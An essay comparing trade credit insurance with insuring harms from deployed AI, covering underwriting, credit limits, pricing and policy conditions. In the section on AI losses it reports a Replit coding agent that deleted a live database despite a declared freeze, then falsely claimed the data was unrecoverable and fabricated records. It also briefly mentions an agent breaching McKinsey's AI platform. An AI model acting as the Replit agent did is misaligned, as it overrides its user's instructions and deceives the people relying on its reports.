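# Trade credit insurance as a model for insuring harms from deployed AI

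## What does trade credit insurance cover, and what losses do deployed AI systems cause?

Trade credit insurance pays a business when a business customer fails to pay for goods or services it has already received. European insurers have sold it for about a century. Unusually, the insurer takes on the risk of those customers even though it has no contract with them. Insurance for harms from artificial intelligence is far newer and raises a similar problem. A business that deploys an AI system depends on a system whose failures it cannot fully predict, and its insurer needs some way to assess that system, cap the amount at stake and charge for the risk. Trade credit insurers have long done this with the companies that owe their policyholders money. Whether their method could work for AI depends first on how similar the two kinds of loss are.

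### One insured sale

Suppose a German manufacturer ships €100,000 of machine parts to a Spanish distributor and gives it 60 days to pay. That delay is trade credit: the manufacturer has in effect made the distributor an unsecured two-month loan. On day 40 the distributor becomes insolvent. The manufacturer has a policy that covers this distributor up to €150,000 and pays 90% of a covered loss, so the insurer pays €90,000 and the manufacturer bears the other €10,000. (The sums are invented, but the proportions are ordinary.)

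The three parties are the manufacturer, which holds the policy, the distributor, which is the buyer, and the insurer. The buyer never signs the policy. *Issues note on macroprudential aspects of trade credit insurance* (2022), from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, says the buyer may not even know that the policy exists. By contrast, the buyer arranges a letter of credit, the competing product that banks sell, and informs the seller. According to the trade finance publication Trade Treasury Payments, a property insurer looks at something its own customer owns, while a trade credit insurer looks at its customer's customer.

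The €150,000 in the example is the credit limit, the most the insurer will cover on one buyer for one policyholder. The insurer sets it using its own information about the buyer. A seller may trade above the limit, but at its own risk. If the manufacturer had let €200,000 of unpaid invoices build up, it would have borne at least €50,000 of the loss itself.

The 90% is the insured percentage, the share of a covered loss that the insurer pays. The ESRB gives 80–90% as the usual range in the EU, applied from the first euro of loss. A less common design, excess-of-loss cover, pays only for losses above a threshold. Either type of policy may also cap the insurer's total payout. Insurers often set this cap as a multiple of the premium, according to the International Credit Insurance & Surety Association (ICISA), the industry's trade body.

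Insolvency is the clearest trigger for a claim, but many buyers fail to pay without becoming formally insolvent. Policies therefore also cover protracted default, which means failure to pay within a period set in the policy. ICISA's *TCI glossary* describes a waiting period, usually starting from the invoice's due date, after which the seller may submit its claim. Many export policies also cover political risk, where events in the buyer's country block a payment that the buyer could otherwise have made.

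Trade credit insurance does not cover losses caused by the seller's own failures, which matters a good deal for the comparison with AI. The ESRB notes that the insurer does not pay when the buyer withholds money because of a dispute or because the seller failed to perform the contract. If the machine parts were defective and the distributor refused to pay for them, the manufacturer would have no claim.

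Most sellers buy a whole-turnover policy, which covers all or nearly all of their credit sales to other businesses, rather than insuring one sale at a time. The reason is adverse selection, the tendency of worse risks to buy more insurance when the insurer cannot tell them apart from better ones. A manufacturer often knows which customers have started paying late or asking for extra time. If it could insure only those customers, it would, and the insurer would be covering the worst debtors at a price meant for average ones.

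Moral hazard is a separate problem, in which the policyholder takes less care once insurance covers the loss. A seller with full cover could ship to anybody who placed an order. The uninsured 10% gives the seller some reason to keep checking its customers. So does the insurer's right, under the usual policy, to cut or withdraw a credit limit for future deliveries at any time.

### The size of the market

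According to the ESRB, insurers covered about €2.4 trillion of trade credit risk worldwide in 2020. This figure is the total of the credit limits that insurers had granted, and sellers in EU countries were using only around 40% of theirs. Even in this well-documented market, exposure, the amount or activity at risk, can therefore mean either the limits granted or the invoices outstanding. The limits are higher because they are meant to leave sellers room to sell more without going back to the insurer.

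For 2025, ICISA reported that its members had €3.6 trillion of insured exposure, took in €9 billion in premiums and paid €3.2 billion in claims. These figures include a separate line of credit and political risk business, so the €3.6 trillion is probably not directly comparable with the 2020 number. In its centenary report, ICISA put the exposure related to trade receivables (the invoices that customers owe) at over €3 trillion. Members paid about nine cents in claims for every €100 of total insured exposure. Most buyers pay their bills, and the insurer's business depends on identifying the few that will not.

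Three European companies dominate trade credit insurance. According to the ESRB, Allianz Trade (then called Euler Hermes), Atradius and Coface held 27%, 19% and 15% of the world market by premiums at the end of 2020. *Credit Insurance Market 2026* (2026), by the insurance broker AU Group, estimates their shares at the end of 2025 at 30%, 22% and 14%. Some of the apparent rise in their combined share may be due to AU Group leaving out Sinosure, China's large state-owned insurer. The ESRB attributes the concentration to the cost of data, because an insurer needs records on a very large number of buyers, and systems to keep assessing them, before it can compete. Allianz Trade's product page, *Trade Credit Insurance*, advertises risk grades on 289 million businesses and some 75,000 corporate customers, which is thousands of graded businesses for each customer.

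Even so, most trade is uninsured. ICISA estimates that private and public insurers covered about 15% of world trade in 2024, or €9.25 trillion of transactions. Insured sales over a year can exceed insurers' exposure because a 60-day credit line can be reused about six times. The ESRB cites a much higher figure, 60%, for the insurers' share of credit risk in international trade, while sellers in domestic trade keep about 85% of the risk themselves. These estimates are shares of different totals. World trade includes sales paid for in advance and sales between companies in the same group, neither of which needs credit insurance. Sellers that know their customers well or can demand cash often go without a policy, which may be reasonable. An uninsured risk is not always a gap in the market, so a lack of insurance for AI harms should not be taken as proof of one.

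### Who stands behind an AI system

A deployed AI system usually involves more firms than the two connected by an unpaid invoice. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain that begins with the foundation model provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains a general-purpose model. A developer builds a product on that model, as Cursor does for programming and Harvey does for legal work. The deployer is the business that uses the product in its own operations or services, such as a bank or a hospital group. The chain ends with whoever is harmed, who may be the deployer, one of its customers, or someone who has never dealt with any of these companies. One firm can occupy several places in the chain.

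Many of the people who wrote that report work for insurers and brokers, and they sort losses as an insurer would. A first-party loss is damage to the policyholder's own systems, data, operations or reputation. Liability arises when the policyholder's AI product or service harms someone else, who then sues. Two well-known incidents show the difference, though both are a little more complicated than the usual account.

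The first-party case dates from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. (An AI agent carries out actions, such as running code, as well as producing text.) According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the agent deleted the live database after nine days of work. The database held 1,206 records on executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, typing the instruction in capital letters eleven times, but the freeze existed only as text in a conversation. Replit's platform had no way to enforce it, and development work and live data shared a single database, so nothing prevented the agent from deleting the records.

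The agent then falsely told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin restored it manually. Trout and colleagues add that the agent faked about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion, but in TechTarget's timeline, Lemkin was already complaining about fake data before posting about the lost database. The fabricated records therefore look like a separate fault. The distinction would matter to a claims adjuster because one event and two events may be different claims under a policy.

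None of these accounts gives the amount SaaStr lost. Since the data was recovered, the loss was probably mostly working time. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. A refund returns the price of the tool, which may be unrelated to the value of what the tool destroys. If the records had been lost permanently, SaaStr would have had to absorb the loss or try to recover it from Replit. The same deletion would be a first-party loss under a policy held by SaaStr and, if SaaStr sued, a liability claim under one held by Replit.

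The liability case is older and smaller. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the site ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

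Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Air Canada paid as the deployer, and the decision names no developer or model provider.

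Trout and colleagues describe the refund policy as a hallucination, a false statement that an AI model generates and presents as fact. That may be right, but the tribunal made no such finding, because Air Canada gave it no information about how the chatbot worked. The answer could equally have come from outdated text loaded into a simpler program. The cause was irrelevant to Moffatt's claim but would matter a great deal to an insurer. Outdated text gives the same wrong answer to every passenger who asks until somebody corrects it, while a model that generates each answer afresh may be wrong only occasionally.

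### How large the losses can get, and what to count

Most claims for sums much larger than C$812 are in cases that courts have yet to decide. Trout and colleagues cite Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that is suing Google over false statements in its AI search feature and says they cost it tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. They also point to a growing number of wrongful death suits, which they think could each settle for millions or tens of millions. By their count, US consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits in 2025, up 140% from the year before. Some of these suits will fail, but an insurer that has agreed to cover legal defence must pay for it even when the policyholder wins.

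The causes are just as varied. The same report groups them into four kinds:

- unreliable performance, where it places Air Canada;
- pursuit of something other than what the developer or customer intended, where it places Replit;
- security holes, as when an autonomous agent broke into an internal AI platform at the consultancy McKinsey within two hours;
- failures that emerge when many agents interact, for which its example comes from an experiment.

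A trade credit insurer has an easier task than an insurer of AI harms. Buyers fail to pay for many reasons, but the loss is nearly always an undisputed overdue debt.

Exposure is also harder to define for AI than for trade credit, where it is the money owed. AI exposure could be measured by the number of users, transactions or actions, and the result depends on which is chosen. For Air Canada's chatbot, it might have been the number of all conversations, the number about refunds, or the total value of the fares that passengers discussed. Trout and colleagues favour the volume of AI use over the policyholder's revenue or headcount, because use can jump when a company moves from a trial to full operation while revenue and headcount barely change.

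Adverse selection and moral hazard affect AI insurance as they do trade credit insurance. Two voice agents that give financial advice may look identical on an application form, though only one has output filters and a person checking the difficult calls. If the insurer charges both deployers the same premium, the more careful one has reason to go elsewhere. A deployer with generous cover might also stop having a person check difficult calls.

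Accumulation risk is the risk that one cause produces losses under many policies at once. In trade credit, the usual cause is a recession, which pushes many buyers into default together. In AI, it could be a defect in a single widely used model. According to a figure used by Trout and colleagues, three foundation model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so thousands of otherwise unrelated policyholders may depend on the same product.

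### The policyholder as victim and as defendant

Trade credit insurance differs most from AI liability insurance in the policyholder's role in the loss. Trade credit insurance covers the victim, a seller that delivered goods and has not been paid, while AI liability insurance covers the party accused of causing the harm.

A trade credit policy does not pay when the seller's own performance is at fault. That is roughly the central risk an AI liability policy covers, because it pays when the policyholder's own product or service has let somebody down. This contrast is an inference from the two sets of definitions, but the exclusion for disputes makes it hard to avoid.

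A trade credit claim is easier to prove than a claim like Moffatt's. It needs an invoice, a delivery and either an insolvency or a date that has passed. Moffatt had to establish that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was inaccurate, that it had been negligent, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that the reliance caused a loss. The amount of a trade credit loss is also easier to establish. Seller and buyer agree on an invoice before anything goes wrong, so the insurer can set a limit against a known number. The tribunal had to work out Moffatt's damages afterwards, from a telephone estimate of what the reduced fare would have been.

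After a buyer defaults, the seller and its insurer both want to find the buyer's assets and collect the debt, so the seller has every reason to share what it knows. A deployer facing a lawsuit shares its insurer's interest in defeating the claim, but it has less reason to give a frank account of how the system failed, because the records that would explain the failure to the insurer may also help the person suing.

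Control is probably the most important of these differences. A seller decides how much to ship to a buyer but has little control over whether the buyer stays solvent. A deployer chooses the AI system, decides what it may access, writes its instructions and can switch it off. A deployer's insurer therefore judges both its customer's conduct and the quality of a system that another company built.

First-party cover is closer to trade credit insurance. If SaaStr had held a policy against damage from Replit's agent, it would have been the victim of another company's failure, much like the manufacturer with the insolvent distributor. The fit is still loose, because SaaStr was giving the agent its instructions and accepts some blame for never having considered that its test and live data might share one database. An insurer would want to know who should have checked. A seller whose buyer goes bankrupt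 rarely faces that kind of question, because it did not run the buyer's business.

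## How does an insurer rate and price a buyer it has never dealt with?

The manufacturer's insurer did not run the distributor's business either, and may never have spoken to anyone there, yet it stood to lose up to €135,000 (90% of the €150,000 limit) if the distributor failed. It took on that risk through two separate decisions, accepting the manufacturer as a policyholder and setting a credit limit on the distributor.

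Atradius splits underwriting between different departments, according to *A message from the Management Board* and the 2025 accounts that follow it. Its commercial units handle policy underwriting (choosing policyholders and agreeing terms with them), while its Risk Services units handle buyer underwriting (deciding how much to cover on each buyer). Coface's *Universal Registration Document 2024* describes much the same division, and adds that the staff who set credit limits have no sales targets and that their pay does not depend on commercial success. Generous limits make a policy easier to sell, so a salesperson who also set them would be tempted to approve a buyer in order to win the policyholder's business.

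When deciding on the policy, the insurer looks at the manufacturer's industry, its past losses, how long its invoices have been outstanding and how it manages credit internally, according to *Let's Talk about Trade Credit Insurance*, an Actuarial Review article by the actuary Maheswaran Sudagar. Once the policy is in place, the manufacturer gives the insurer a full list of the buyers it supplies on credit. *Buyer risk underwriting in trade credit insurance* (2018) explains that the list includes each buyer's registration number, the credit limit requested and any guarantees the manufacturer already holds. The insurer may grant all, part or none of the requested limit, and usually gives its reasons for a restriction.

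### From a registration number to a grade

An insurer can use the distributor's registration number to find its public record, including filed accounts, lawsuits and insolvency filings. Atradius' *What is underwriting in credit insurance?* (2025) lists what its underwriters examine in that record: debt, liquidity, margins and the cash the business generates. They then consider the buyer's industry and, for exports, its country.

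Filed accounts are often many months old when an underwriter reads them, so more recent figures are valuable. The policy does not require the distributor to supply them, but Atradius considers how responsive and open a buyer is about its finances, so the distributor may lose some of its credit if it refuses. Some warning signs can look like good news. For example, a sudden jump in orders may mean that the distributor is growing, or that it is in trouble and is stocking up while suppliers still trust it.

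Coface buys information from about 100 providers, and 300 credit analysts in 55 centres use it to grade companies on an eleven-point scale from 0, for a company in insolvency proceedings, to 10, for an excellent risk. The grade reflects earlier assessments and the current probability of default. An underwriter in the buyer's own country normally decides on cover, so someone in Spain would judge the distributor. A second underwriter who understands the manufacturer's business can then adjust the amount. An individual underwriter can approve up to €15 million, depending on seniority. Larger amounts need two signatures, and anything above €40 million goes to head office.

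A request for €150,000 would probably never reach a person. Coface makes about 12,000 of these decisions a day, and its software answers around 65% of requests instantly, which leaves roughly 4,000 a day for people. Its database covers 220 million companies, more than 700,000 for each credit analyst, so nobody at Coface can have studied the accounts of most of them. The figure is best read as the number of companies on which Coface holds some information. The same probably applies to the 289 million businesses that Allianz Trade advertises.

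A trade credit insurer can afford to grade a buyer because the same information serves every policyholder that sells to it. Coface took in €1,845 million in 2024 from about 100,000 clients, an average of around €18,000 each, which would not pay for a separate investigation of every buyer on a client's list.

Insurers have better information on some buyers than others, however. In a summer 2025 survey of ICISA members, 41% of the trade credit insurers that responded were using AI, mostly to underwrite risks. ICISA warns that missing data on some regions or types of company, or too much reliance on negative signals, can distort the AI's results. A sound company in a country where few businesses publish accounts may get a low limit simply because the insurer knows little about it.

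To use a grade in pricing, the insurer must also know how often companies with that grade fail. Trade credit insurers have plenty of failures to learn from. If 1% of a million graded buyers default in a year, the insurer gets 10,000 cases to check its eleven grades against.

Coface uses a different method where such records are thin. Its "Single Risk" policies cover individual transactions, generally worth more than €5 million, with credit terms of one to seven years. Although Coface has decades of default statistics, it has less data on defaults for these deals, so a small team of experts prices them separately. The policies brought in about 1.1% of Coface's turnover in 2024. This expert pricing is probably a better guide to early AI insurance than the pricing in Coface's main business.

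### Buyers that the insurer does not grade

Insurers do not approve every buyer themselves. Most Atradius policies let sellers set their own limits for small amounts, under strict conditions. These discretionary limits usually stop at €20,000 per buyer, and Atradius does not record the resulting exposure on its system. If a new customer wants €8,000 of parts on credit, the manufacturer can carry out the checks in its policy and ship the same day. For that sale, the insurer relies on its earlier judgement of the manufacturer.

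Some competitors apply this approach to much larger amounts. Coface describes niche insurers that avoid part of the cost of a worldwide database by letting policyholders with good credit management choose more of their buyers themselves. These insurers pay only for losses above a large deductible, which the policyholder must bear first. Coface names AIG as the largest of them.

A trade credit insurer can cover a buyer without grading it, by assessing how the policyholder chooses and monitors buyers. A low limit or a high deductible protects the insurer against what it does not know. The same approach might suit an insurer that knows a deployer well but has little evidence about the deployer's AI system.

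### What other suppliers report

The manufacturer knows how promptly the distributor pays it. The manufacturer's insurer may also cover a dozen other firms that supply the same distributor, and it hears from them too. Atradius points out that buyers short of cash keep paying their important suppliers on time for longer than their minor ones. A small supplier can therefore see late payments before a large supplier notices a problem.

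Suppose that the distributor pays its packaging supplier three weeks late in March and asks a haulier for more time in April. It cannot do without the manufacturer's parts, so it pays those invoices promptly until June, and the manufacturer sees no sign of trouble that spring. By the end of April, however, the insurer has reports of both problems and can reduce the manufacturer's limit before the next large delivery.

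An insurer still sees only part of a buyer's dealings. Coface cites an ICISA estimate that credit insurance covers 13% of trade receivables worldwide, and several insurers share that business. Many of the distributor's suppliers may therefore report to a competitor or to nobody. Insurers get some of the missing information from credit bureaus. Policyholders also have more reason to report a late payment than a punctual one, which may make some buyers look worse than they are.

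An insurer can change a buyer's grade whenever it receives new information. Atradius reviews every buyer on which it has significant exposure at least once a year, and again whenever it receives substantial new information. It reviews weaker buyers more often. Allianz Trade promises its customers that it monitors their buyers every day. The two descriptions are compatible if software checks incoming data daily and a person reopens the file only when something important has changed.

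### One cap across all policies

Insuring many of the distributor's suppliers gives the insurer better information, but they will all claim at about the same time if the distributor fails. Atradius therefore sets a total risk capacity for each buyer and issues limits to individual policyholders based on that assessment. It can also set a combined limit for companies in the same group, since a parent company's collapse may bring down its subsidiaries.

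Suppose the insurer will risk €1 million on the distributor and has already granted other suppliers limits totalling €900,000. If the manufacturer now asks for €150,000, it will get no more than €100,000 unless the insurer raises the €1 million maximum, even if the distributor is in excellent financial health. A seller's limit depends partly on how much cover other sellers already have, which the seller cannot know.

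At the end of 2025, the limits that Atradius had registered on individual buyers added up to €977 billion, including some business it reinsures for other insurers. Buyer groups with limits of €1 billion or more accounted for €69.6 billion of this, so there were at most 69 such groups. The failure of just one of them could in principle cost more than all the claims on Atradius's credit insurance in 2025, which came to €823 million.

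In practice it would probably cost much less, because buyers rarely owe their full limits. Atradius estimates that debts across its portfolio are usually 10–30% of the limits, but acknowledges it "normally does not know" the outstanding amount for a particular buyer. The ESRB's figure for sellers in the EU was around 40%. Actuarial Review suggests 60% as a long-term assumption for pricing.

These estimates may refer to different things. A company about to fail may have used all the credit its suppliers allow, so its debts could then be well above their average on an ordinary day. Even so, the highest estimate is six times the lowest, although the industry is mature and the debt it insures is simple. Insurers can tolerate this uncertainty because the credit limit caps what they pay. An AI insurer might likewise manage with a rough measure of exposure if its policy set a firm limit on its payout.

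### From a default rate to a premium

The expected cost of claims is the product of four numbers:

expected claims = exposure × probability of default × share lost × insured percentage

Exposure here means the invoices unpaid at default. The share lost is the part of that amount still unpaid after debt collection and any payment from the insolvent company's assets. Actuarial Review gives a three-factor version that includes the insured percentage in the share lost. Before accounting for the part the policyholder bears, it puts the share lost between 20% for a portfolio with good collateral and 100% for one with none. Most trade debt has no collateral, so the share lost is likely to be high.

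Suppose the manufacturer sells €50 million of parts a year, all on 60-day terms. At any moment its customers owe it about €50 million × 60/365, or €8.2 million. Assume that 1% of them default in a year, that 90% of the money they owe is lost and that the policy pays 90% of the loss. The calculation is then:

€8.2 million × 1% × 90% × 90% = about €67,000

That is 0.13% of turnover. Applying the 1% default rate to the whole €50 million would give a figure about six times too high, because by the time a customer fails, it has already paid for most of the year's deliveries.

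The premium must also pay for staff, data, brokers and capital. An insurer aiming for a loss ratio of 50%, meaning that claims use up half the premium, needs to charge about €133,000, or 0.27% of turnover. This is consistent with Allianz Trade's statement on its sales page that the premium is in many cases below 0.5% of turnover, though a sales page is only a loose check.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as these variations on the example show.

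| Assumption changed | Expected claims | Premium at a 50% loss ratio | Share of turnover |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | €67,000 | €133,000 | 0.27% |
| 30-day terms | €33,000 | €67,000 | 0.13% |
| 120-day terms | €133,000 | €266,000 | 0.53% |
| 2% default rate | €133,000 | €266,000 | 0.53% |
| Only half the debt lost | €37,000 | €74,000 | 0.15% |

The 1% default rate in the example is invented, but Atradius's accounts allow a rough check. In 2025 it had credit insurance claims of €823 million on limits of €956 billion. If buyers were using 10–30% of those limits, claims were between 0.29% and 0.86% of the money owed. Assuming, as in the example, that 90% of the debt is lost in a default and 90% of that loss is insured, this implies a default rate of between about 0.35% and 1.1%. The example's 1% is towards the upper end of that range.

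### A price for the portfolio and a limit for the buyer

A poor grade for the distributor would have little effect on the manufacturer's premium. According to Actuarial Review, the insurer sets the premium from a weighted average of the risk scores of all the seller's buyers. One weak buyer among a hundred hardly changes that average. Coface has a similar measure of the average quality of a policyholder's customers.

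The poor grade would instead reduce the distributor's limit, perhaps to zero. The insurer deals with a bad buyer mainly by covering less of its debt rather than by charging more. This suits a product where the premium rate is fixed for the policy period but the insurer can change a limit at any time. If the distributor's credit worsens in April, the insurer can cut the limit then instead of waiting for the annual renewal.

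Because Atradius can withdraw credit limits, it generally treats its commitment under a credit insurance contract, for accounting purposes, as ending at the close of the month plus any notice period, even though the policy may run for a year or two. The premium therefore has to be about right for the whole portfolio, given that the insurer will remove some of the worst risks along the way. The insurer does not have to forecast every buyer's solvency a year ahead. An AI insurer that had to keep its cover unchanged for a full year would need a much better forecast.

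### What the average hides

The calculation gives expected claims of €67,000 whether the manufacturer has a hundred customers or five, but these are very different policies for the insurer.

With a hundred equal customers, each owes about €82,000, and one default costs the insurer €67,000. The insurer expects one default a year and has roughly an 8% chance of three or more, which would be a bad but affordable year. With five equal customers, each owes €1.64 million. In about 95 years out of 100, none defaults and the insurer pays nothing. In the other five, it pays at least €1.33 million, or ten years of premiums. Both calculations assume that customers fail independently, which is not true in a recession.

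A seller's loss history is a poor guide to pricing the five-customer policy. Even if the 1% default rate is correct, there is a 78% chance of five years without a claim, and that clean record would tempt both sides to think the premium is too high. With a hundred customers, five years should produce about five defaults, so the record is more informative. Coface's pricing software uses both past and expected results, and its policies may include a bonus or penalty on top of the basic rate.

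Insurers such as Atradius and Coface also add a charge, or loading, for the capital they must hold against unusually bad years. In its accounts, Atradius assumes a cost of 7.25% a year on enough capital to cover losses with 99.5% confidence, though its pricing models may use a different assumption. At this rate, a policy that tied up €300,000 of capital would need an extra charge of about €22,000 a year, or 0.04% of the manufacturer's turnover. The five-customer policy would usually need more capital than the hundred-customer one, and so a higher premium for the same expected claims.

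Reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, limits an insurer's losses from its largest buyers. Atradius passes a fixed share of premiums and claims to reinsurers for most of its business. A separate arrangement pays when losses from a single buyer group exceed a set amount, up to a limit that Atradius considers very unlikely to be exceeded. Its leading reinsurers must approve the largest exposures. For credit insurance, reinsurance cost Atradius a net €124 million in 2025, about 6% of revenue. The rating agency AM Best regards Atradius's heavy dependence on reinsurers as a weakness, partly offset by their number and credit quality.

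The technical price is a starting point for Atradius's underwriters, who must still sell the policy in a competitive market. Prices in this business tend to fall slowly between crises. Reinsurance News reported that Coface's prices fell by 1.3% in the first half of 2026, which Coface described as slightly better than its historical average.

### Loss ratios in practice

The 50% target in the example is close to the loss ratio that Actuarial Review gives as typical for whole-turnover policies, which is in the low to mid 50s. Recent ratios in Europe have been lower. Atradius's ratio, before reinsurance, was 27.8% in 2021 and between 38.7% and 41.2% from 2022 to 2025. Coface's was 36.7% in the first half of 2026.

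Smaller insurers' loss ratios can vary more from year to year. Credendo's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a loss ratio after reinsurance of 26.4% for 2023, 34.5% for 2024 and 45.4% for 2025. Credendo is a Belgian group that also insures political risks and longer-term projects, so its results don't reflect trade credit insurance alone. Even at a large insurer, a modest change in claims can change profit a lot. Coface (2026) reported that its insurance revenue fell by 0.9% in 2025 while its underwriting income after reinsurance fell by 23.4%.

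Atradius reports a 2025 claims ratio of 38.9% by its internal method and 33.6% under international accounting standards for the same business. A gap of five percentage points between two insurers may therefore reflect only a difference in accounting methods.

The recent ratios probably also make the business look more profitable than it is over the long run. AM Best noted that claims at Atradius were still returning to normal in 2024 after the low levels of 2021 and 2022. Atlas Magazine's *Credit insurance market* puts the industry's combined ratio, which adds operating costs to claims, at 76% in 2024, compared with an average of 80% over the previous ten years. An insurer that based its prices only on the past few years would be assuming that those years were typical.

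If the manufacturer's insurer had the same loss ratio as Atradius's credit insurance business in 2025, 40.7%, the premium in the example would rise from €133,000 to about €164,000, or 0.33% of turnover, still below Allianz Trade's 0.5%. Of the €164,000, €67,000 would go on claims and, at Atradius's expense ratio, about €58,000 on running costs, including brokers' commissions. The remaining €39,000 would have to cover reinsurance, capital and profit. Running costs are nearly as large as claims, even for a company that spreads the cost of its data over very many buyers. An AI insurer that had to pay for a fresh technical assessment of each system would struggle to match those proportions on a small policy.

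Trade credit insurers also learn of their mistakes quickly. Most policies cover credit periods of up to 180 days, and Atradius reports that only the latest four to six months of insured deliveries have very few claims. If the manufacturer's premium is too low, the insurer may well see the evidence before it renews the policy a second time. By contrast, the tribunal decided Moffatt's small claim against Air Canada more than a year after the chatbot gave its answer.

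## What must a seller do to get cover and keep it?

The policy covers a customer's unpaid invoice only if the manufacturer's sale met certain conditions, which the insurer can check when the manufacturer claims. QBE's *Factoring (EU) Trade Credit Insurance Policy* puts several of these conditions in the clause that grants the cover. The debt must arise from goods shipped during the policy period to an insured buyer in an approved country. The seller must have made the sale in the course of its stated business and "in accordance with the Credit Management Procedures", and must have invoiced the buyer within a maximum period.

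An insurer with millions of buyers on its books cannot watch each delivery, so it relies on the seller. The seller often knows the customer better, decides what to ship and may profit from a risky sale. Most of the conditions of cover make it safer to rely on the seller.

### Conditions on each sale

A whole-turnover policy stops the manufacturer from insuring only its doubtful customers, but the insurer still needs to know what the manufacturer sold. Allianz Trade lists a turnover declaration among a policyholder's main duties, along with requesting credit limits and reporting overdue buyers. At the 0.27% rate in the earlier example, a manufacturer that declared €40 million of sales instead of €50 million would save about €27,000 in premium. If it left out its safest customers, the insurer would also be covering a riskier group than the one it priced.

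A credit limit applies to one legal entity. legalguide.ie's *Credit Insurance* lists the usual exclusions, which include sales to the wrong buyer, amounts above the limit and sales on payment terms the policy does not allow. If the manufacturer has a limit on the distributor but contracts with a similarly named sister company, it may have no cover.

The deadline for invoicing stops a seller from giving extra credit by delaying the invoice. In a 2014 sample policy from Atradius, the maximum credit terms run from the invoice date. Without a deadline, the manufacturer could deliver in January, invoice in March and give the distributor four months' credit while reporting two.

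The uninsured share is meant to limit moral hazard, so the seller has to keep it. QBE requires the policyholder to retain "for its own account" everything above the insured percentage and any debt above the credit limit. The manufacturer therefore cannot insure the last 10% with another insurer.

Even so, a 10% uninsured share is a weak deterrent for a seller with a good profit margin. Suppose the €100,000 order costs the manufacturer €80,000 to make. If it ships to a distributor that is certain to fail, the insurer pays €90,000 and the manufacturer still makes €10,000. As long as the alternative is no sale, the uninsured share would never stop this manufacturer from shipping. The insurer needs other ways to stop it, mainly the credit limit and the rules on late payment.

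### When a buyer pays late

IFFCO Tokio's *Credit Insurance Policy*, an Indian wording, requires the seller to report adverse information about a buyer within 10 days of learning it. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) advises policyholders that they will probably have to report overdue invoices and any event likely to lead to non-payment. So the manufacturer may have to report a worrying phone call from the distributor before any invoice is overdue.

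Sellers have a reason not to report a buyer's late payment. The insurer may respond by cutting the distributor's limit, and the manufacturer could then lose a good customer over what turns out to be a short delay. Policies discourage this by penalizing late reporting, which legalguide.ie lists among the usual exclusions. A manufacturer that hides a problem to protect the limit may therefore lose its claim on deliveries it has already made.

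The same list excludes sales to a buyer that is overdue by more than the policy allows. Say the policy allows 30 days and the distributor misses a payment due on 1 June. The manufacturer can keep making insured deliveries until 1 July, as long as the insurer leaves the limit in place. After that, the manufacturer ships at its own risk until the distributor has caught up. The exclusion applies automatically, even if the insurer has not yet heard about the missed payment.

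The manufacturer may prefer to give the distributor more time to pay, and policies usually allow some extension. In a sample policy published as IDFC First Bank's *Wordings of Trade and Credit Insurance*, the maximum credit period includes any extension, so a seller can extend shorter terms up to that limit but needs the insurer's agreement to go beyond it.

If the distributor still does not pay but is not insolvent, the waiting period for protracted default begins. This period separates customers that will not pay from those that are merely slow. It also gives complaints about the goods time to emerge and the manufacturer or a debt collector a chance to recover the money. During the wait, the policy typically requires the manufacturer to take reasonable steps to limit the loss.

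### Disputes and other exclusions

If a buyer refuses to pay because it says the goods were faulty, the insurer does not yet treat this as a default. QBE excludes a disputed debt "pending final resolution of such dispute in the Insured's favour". Once the seller has won, the buyer normally gets another 30 days to pay before the debt counts as overdue.

This exclusion lets the insurer judge the distributor's finances without also judging the manufacturer's parts, but it leaves a gap in the manufacturer's cover. A distributor that is short of cash can complain about the parts to gain time, and the manufacturer may then have to win a lawsuit before its insurer will consider the claim.

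Other exclusions apply to sales for which a credit assessment would be unreliable or irrelevant. QBE's *Selective (EU) Trade Credit Insurance Policy Wording* excludes sales to the policyholder's group companies, public bodies, registered charities and consumers. The reason is clearest for group companies, since a parent that could insure invoices to its own subsidiary could let the subsidiary fail and collect the insurance.

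### Cover that the insurer can withdraw

The insurer can usually cut or withdraw a buyer's limit during the policy year, but only for future deliveries. If it withdraws the distributor's limit on 30 April, it still covers the delivery made on 20 April but won't cover the one planned for 10 May.

The manufacturer may have made the parts for the May delivery by then. If they are standard parts, it can sell them to another customer, perhaps at a discount. If it made them to the distributor's design, they may be worth little more than scrap. For sellers that want to avoid this risk, some insurers offer non-cancellable limits, which the insurer cannot change for an agreed period.

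Yang, Bakshi and Chen (2021), in *Trade Credit Insurance: Operational Value and Contract Choice*, used game theory to work out when each type of contract serves the seller better. Their model has one seller, one insurer and a single order on credit, and events happen in this order:

1. The seller and the insurer agree on a premium and a deductible. A cancellable contract also sets a refund.
2. The insurer decides whether to spend money on monitoring the buyer. The seller cannot verify how much effort it makes.
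3. Monitoring may reveal that the buyer's risk of default is low, medium or high. If the insurer finds nothing, it cannot tell this apart from good news.
4. Under a cancellable contract, the insurer may now withdraw cover and pay the refund.
5. The seller either ships to the buyer or sells the goods elsewhere for less.

In this model, shipping makes sense for the seller and insurer taken together when

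(1 − β) × r ≥ r₀

where β is the probability of default, r is the invoice price and r₀ is what the goods would fetch elsewhere. The trouble is that neither party bears all the consequences of the decision, so each may prefer something different.

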